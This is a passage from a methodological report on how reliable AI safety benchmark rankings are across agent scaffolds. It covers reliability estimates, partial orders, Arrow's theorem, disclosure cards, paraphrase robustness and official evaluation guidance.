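Most of that gain comes from adding benchmarks. A G of 0.251 means the error variance in a model's average is (1 − 0.251)/0.251, or 2.98, times the variance of the lasting differences between models. If all the error came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, tripling the number of benchmarks would cut the ratio to 0.99 and raise G to 1/(1 + 0.99), or 0.50, without any new scaffolds.

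Gringras also reports that the model-by-benchmark interaction makes up 58.8% of the random variance. This figure and the two values of G are enough to roughly estimate the other components. The first and last values in the table are Gringras's, and the middle two come from that estimate.

| Scaffolds | Benchmarks | G |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | about 0.27 |
| 4 | 12 | about 0.48 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.51 |

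A common reliability target is 0.80, which requires an error ratio of 0.25. If model-by-benchmark variation is the only source of error, that takes 4 × 2.98/0.25, or about 48 benchmarks. The real number is probably higher, because adding benchmarks doesn't reduce the model-by-scaffold interaction, which matters more as the other errors shrink. With eight scaffolds, the same rough estimates give 50 to 75 benchmarks.

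Forty-eight benchmarks of the average size in Gringras's study would contain about 31,000 items, and every model would have to answer all of them in every scaffold. The benchmarks would also need to differ from one another about as much as the four in the study do, but many existing safety benchmarks overlap.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the estimate of 48 benchmarks is very uncertain. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives three benchmarks, fewer than Gringras used. At the bottom, no number would be enough, because there would be no lasting differences to find. Testing more models would be the most useful addition to the study because it would narrow the interval.

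### Reporting a partial order

A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. An evaluator can build one by placing model A above model B only if A leads in every configuration by more than sampling error.

Gringras's sycophancy scores show how this works. With about 500 items per model, the margin for sampling error is roughly 6 percentage points. Seven of the ten pairs are in the same order under direct prompting and in all three scaffolds:

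| Pair | Smallest lead (pp) | Where it occurs | Ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 over Llama 4 | 16.0 | Map-reduce | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 over Mistral | 10.3 | Direct prompting | Yes |
| Mistral over Llama 4 | 3.6 | Map-reduce | No |
| Opus over Llama 4 | 2.4 | Map-reduce | No |
| Opus over DeepSeek | 1.8 | Map-reduce | No |
| DeepSeek over Llama 4 | 0.6 | Map-reduce | No |
| GPT-5.2 over DeepSeek | 0.2 | ReAct | No |

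The evaluator would report that GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy better than Mistral and Llama 4 in all four configurations, and that the data don't establish an order for the other pairs. Opus would not appear in the ranking, even though it had the highest score under direct prompting, with ReAct and with the critic.

The overall safety scores give a different partial order. Opus ranks above DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Mistral because its smallest leads over them across scaffolds (12.0, 3.2 and 2.9 pp, respectively) exceed the margin of about 2.5 pp. Its lead over Llama 4 falls to 1.8 pp under map-reduce, so those two are unranked. The four models other than Opus are also unranked relative to each other.

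Two of those three results are fragile. Testing ten pairs gives ten chances of a false claim, so a standard correction divides the 5% error rate by ten. This raises the margin to about 3.6 pp and leaves only Opus over DeepSeek. Comparing the models item by item would probably narrow the margins and might restore the other two results. Both sycophancy pairs survive the correction. Testing more configurations needs no such correction, because a pair has to pass in all of them.

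A partial order covers only the configurations tested. Suppose two models swap places in 20% of scaffolds. A random sample of four scaffolds would miss the reversal 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>), and an evaluator would need 14 to have a 95% chance of catching it. The report should therefore list the tested configurations next to the ranking.

### Why not combine everything into one ranking?

Readers often want a complete ranking, and an evaluator could produce one by combining the rankings from each configuration. One simple method is to add up each model's ranks. Using the overall scores, Llama 4's ranks in the four configurations add up to 14.5 (the half point comes from a tie) and Mistral's to 15, so Llama 4 comes out slightly ahead. If the evaluator drops GPT-5.2, the sums become 12.5 for Llama 4 and 12 for Mistral, so Mistral comes out ahead even though neither model's scores have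 changed.

Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that this is hard to avoid. With three or more candidates, any rule that always turns the voters' rankings into a complete ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either let other candidates affect the order of a pair or let a single voter decide the whole ranking. Ordering each pair by majority prevents other models from affecting the result, but majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In this data, three pairs, including Mistral and Llama 4, also tie at two configurations each.

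Averaging scores avoids the problem with GPT-5.2, but the models differ far more on sycophancy than on BBQ. An average with equal weights therefore gives sycophancy much more influence over the ranking.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) describe a more general problem in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*. The more the tests in a benchmark disagree about how models rank, the more the combined ranking depends on which tests an evaluator includes and how much weight each gets. Tests that rank the models alike largely avoid this problem, but the evaluator then learns little more from the full set than from any one test.

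*Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when several criteria do allow a consistent ranking. It cites research on sets of rankings for which majority voting never produces a cycle. Another approach, from generalizability theory, is to average over a large enough sample of benchmarks. The average is stable even when the benchmarks disagree, but this could take the 48 or more benchmarks estimated above. A partial order handles disagreement with less testing. Adding a configuration can remove a ranked pair from the order but can never reverse one.

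### Paired formats and checks on sub-calls

Gringras proposes that evaluators report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, because scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between them. Gringras says this takes little work, which seems optimistic. Open-ended answers need a judge, the judge's scores need checking against human ones, and some questions make no sense without their answer options. Gringras also calls a score in only one format uninterpretable, which goes too far, because a company whose chatbot writes free text can reasonably rely on open-ended scores. Reporting both formats is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know how people will use the model.

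A safeguard that takes less work is to check that instructions and answer options reach every call a scaffold makes. The evaluator records the text of each call and searches it for both. Gringras used this method to find that answer options were missing from the calls to map-reduce workers. The check can catch serious mistakes before anyone interprets the scores, though it doesn't show that a model follows the instructions.

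In one of Gringras's tests, the code left the answer options out of the prompt, so four models in three commercial agent frameworks never chose "unknown" on BBQ, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. In another test, Gringras gave a scaffold called the Recursive Language Model a benchmark's restrictive instructions as its system prompt. The instructions stopped the scaffold from working as designed in 10 out of 10 cases with GPT-5.2. Interfaces to language models usually have only one slot for a system prompt, so safety instructions and scaffold instructions compete for it.

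### Scorecards and disclosure cards

Gringras's Scaffold Safety Scorecard deliberately replaces the single overall safety score with a table that has a row for each benchmark and a column for each configuration. It also records whether the evaluators registered their plan, hid the models' identities from the judge, checked the judge's reliability, and tested other ways of analysing the data.

The scorecard colours a cell green if the scaffold lowered the score by no more than 2 pp, amber for a loss of 2 to 5 pp, and red for a larger loss. These bands are narrow for a benchmark with 500 items. At a score of 90%, the change has a standard error of up to 1.9 pp, so chance alone can turn a green cell amber. Adding a confidence interval to each cell would show this uncertainty.

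The scorecard also gives the number needed to harm, which is the number of items per additional unsafe response. The formula is 1 divided by the difference between the scaffold and direct scores. The number is easy to understand, but map-reduce's overall figure of 14 hides differences between models, with about 6 for Opus and 16 for Mistral. Gringras intends the number only for losses, but the formula uses only the size of the difference, so it also gives 111 for Llama 4, whose score rose slightly.

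Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card for each combination of model and benchmark. It contains:

- the exact settings, including the prompt template, sampling, worked examples, scoring rule, numerical precision and a fingerprint of the model's weights
- the score with those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of other settings
- how often a change of settings would alter a pass or fail verdict, at a threshold that someone else has set
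- how stable the ranking is among a declared list of models
- a list of everything the evaluator did not vary.

A card based on the researchers' own results could show that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 69.4% on BBQ across 48 configurations, but that its scores ranged from 33.1% to 86.0%. If a buyer required 70%, two randomly chosen configurations would give different pass/fail results 49.6% of the time.

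The card has no field for a scaffold, because Li and colleagues didn't test any. An evaluator would need to add the scaffold's name, version and internal prompts. Even basic disclosure is still rare. An audit that Gringras cites found that only 18.4% of 4,766 papers on language-model evaluation stated when the evaluation took place.

### Allowing for changes in wording

Most benchmarks ask each question in one wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat a score as the model's true performance plus an effect of the wording and random error. They assume that the wording effects for each question average to zero over all the natural ways of asking it.

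One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using the original questions and sets of paraphrases. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over paraphrases. The gap was as large as 15 percentage points, and its direction varied between models, so it could change a ranking. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gaps were at most 8 percentage points.

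Their first remedy is a clustered bootstrap:

1. Score the model on several paraphrases of each item.
2. Average the scores for each item.
3. Draw items at random with replacement, average their scores, and repeat many times.
4. Take the middle 95% of these averages as the interval for the model's score.

The procedure redraws whole items, not single paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of the same item tend to be similar.

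Their second remedy is an adaptive test based on item response theory, which gives the model several paraphrases of whichever item would be most informative. It reached standard errors similar to the bootstrap's with 4% to 27% of the items. For a 500-item task with 20 paraphrases per item, that would mean 400 to 2,700 responses instead of 10,000. The ordinary benchmark needs only 500, so the adaptive test mostly offsets the extra responses that paraphrasing requires and doesn't reduce the total much below the ordinary benchmark's.

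Unlike the bootstrap, the adaptive test may also report standard errors that are too small, because its formula counts each paraphrase as independent evidence about the model. If answers to paraphrases of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 answers provide about as much information as two independent ones, and the true standard error is roughly three times the reported one.

Neither method covers scaffolds yet, although Jo and Wilson's general equation includes a term for the model's context. Wording effects partly cancel out over a long test because each item has its own paraphrases, but a scaffold's effect on a model does not cancel because the scaffold is the same for every item. To produce an interval that covers untested scaffolds, an evaluator would have to resample the scaffolds too, and resampling only three or four isn't very informative.

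### Cost and gaming

Scaffolds can call the model several times per item, which makes tests more expensive. Gringras's map-reduce used about 4.8 calls per item in runs with recorded call counts, the critic uses two or three, and ReAct usually uses one. Running these three scaffolds plus direct prompting therefore takes about nine or ten times as many calls as direct prompting alone. Testing fewer items could reduce the cost, but a random subset is safer than a selected one until someone shows that selected subsets also work inside scaffolds.

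A more serious objection is that whoever chooses the configurations can influence the ranking. On XSTest, Li and colleagues could rank their three models in any order using ordinary settings. They warn that a developer could also game their disclosure card by choosing which other settings to include.

Partial orders can be manipulated in the same way. If an evaluator leaves map-reduce out of the sycophancy comparison, the number of ranked pairs rises from two to six. Opus and GPT-5.2 then rank above Mistral, and all four other models rank above Llama 4. A developer could drop a scaffold in which its model does badly, and a rival could add an obscure one to erase an unwelcome result.

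Registering the configurations before testing would make both tactics harder, especially if someone other than the developer chooses the configurations. Li and colleagues likewise say that an authority other than the party making the claim should govern any official version of their card. Evaluators can also show whether a result depends on their choices in the analysis. Gringras repeated the main comparison in 18 ways, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. The map-reduce effect was statistically significant in all 18, the critic's in 15 and ReAct's in 12.

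### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance asks evaluators to match the test to its purpose, but it doesn't yet seem to require them to test safety rankings across scaffolds. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. Gringras notes that neither the draft nor the EU's AI Act requires evaluators to run safety benchmarks in scaffolds or in paired formats. Some AI companies already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not for the safety benchmarks in their model cards.

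The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says that evaluators should always score every model the same way, but can vary prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. Conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should document each change they make to the procedure and its effect on the results.

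These principles are sensible, but the document leaves out most of what a safety ranking involves. It focuses on capability tests and excludes agents, refusal testing, and tests of how likely a model is to behave a certain way. For scaffold design, it refers readers to the NIST draft and research papers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that at a July meeting in Seoul, network members discussed unresolved problems in evaluating agents. The network says future publications may cover the excluded areas.
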